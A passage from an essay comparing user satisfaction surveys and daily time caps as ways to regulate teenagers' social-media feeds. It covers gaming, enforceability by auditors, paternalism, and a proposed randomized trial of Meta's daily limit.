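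Personalized recommendation is the only feature the Commission named that the ranking objective controls. If a final decision required Meta to change it, European regulators would have to say what a recommender should optimize for instead, and they would face the same measurement problems that companies do.

### Comparing the two approaches

A survey causes little disruption if it interrupts one view in 200, as Kuaishou's does. The company loses more usage when it acts on answers that conflict with retention, and it can avoid that loss by choosing a question whose answers never do. A cap has definite drawbacks, some of them for users. A teenager who has spent two hours planning a school play loses the same access as one who has been scrolling since dinner, although both can still send messages.

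People will try to game both surveys and caps. Creators already ask viewers for likes and could just as easily ask them to tap "Satisfied". Random sampling offers some protection because the platform chooses who gets the question, so an organized group can't flood the survey with answers the way users sometimes flood the report button. It doesn't prevent gaming by the company, which writes the question and decides when to ask it. With a cap, people will exploit the edges of the definition, such as the 22-minute threshold, give false ages, or switch to other apps.

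Outsiders can enforce a cap much more easily than a rule that a feed must take satisfaction into account. An auditor with a phone and a test account can see whether Instagram stops after two hours. To enforce the satisfaction rule, the auditor would need to know the survey's wording and sample, the accuracy of the predictions, and the weight given to satisfaction. A weight of 20 in the example with videos A and B would comply but change nothing. I therefore expect regulators to keep limiting minutes and notifications, even if better objectives would do more good.

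Surveys are mostly less paternalistic than time limits because users judge the videos themselves, though the company still decides whether to ask if a video was entertaining or if it was good for the world. A time limit overrides what the person wants at that moment. As with beauty filters, that objection is weaker for children, and letting parents lift the limit partly answers it. Scientific American (2026) reports evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on wellbeing than those who don't use it at all. This is a correlation, and happier teenagers may just have more friends to message. If moderate use does improve wellbeing, that favours a limit over a ban, but it doesn't show that two hours is the right limit.

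The two approaches could also support each other. The settlement's auditor and the states are supposed to assess both whether Meta has installed the new features and whether the features work, so they need a measure of how teenagers are doing. Meta could provide one by running a randomized trial, as it could have done for Take a Break, in which some teenagers get the daily limit a few months before the rest. If Meta also asked both groups about their use of other apps, the trial would show how many of the lost minutes went to TikTok.
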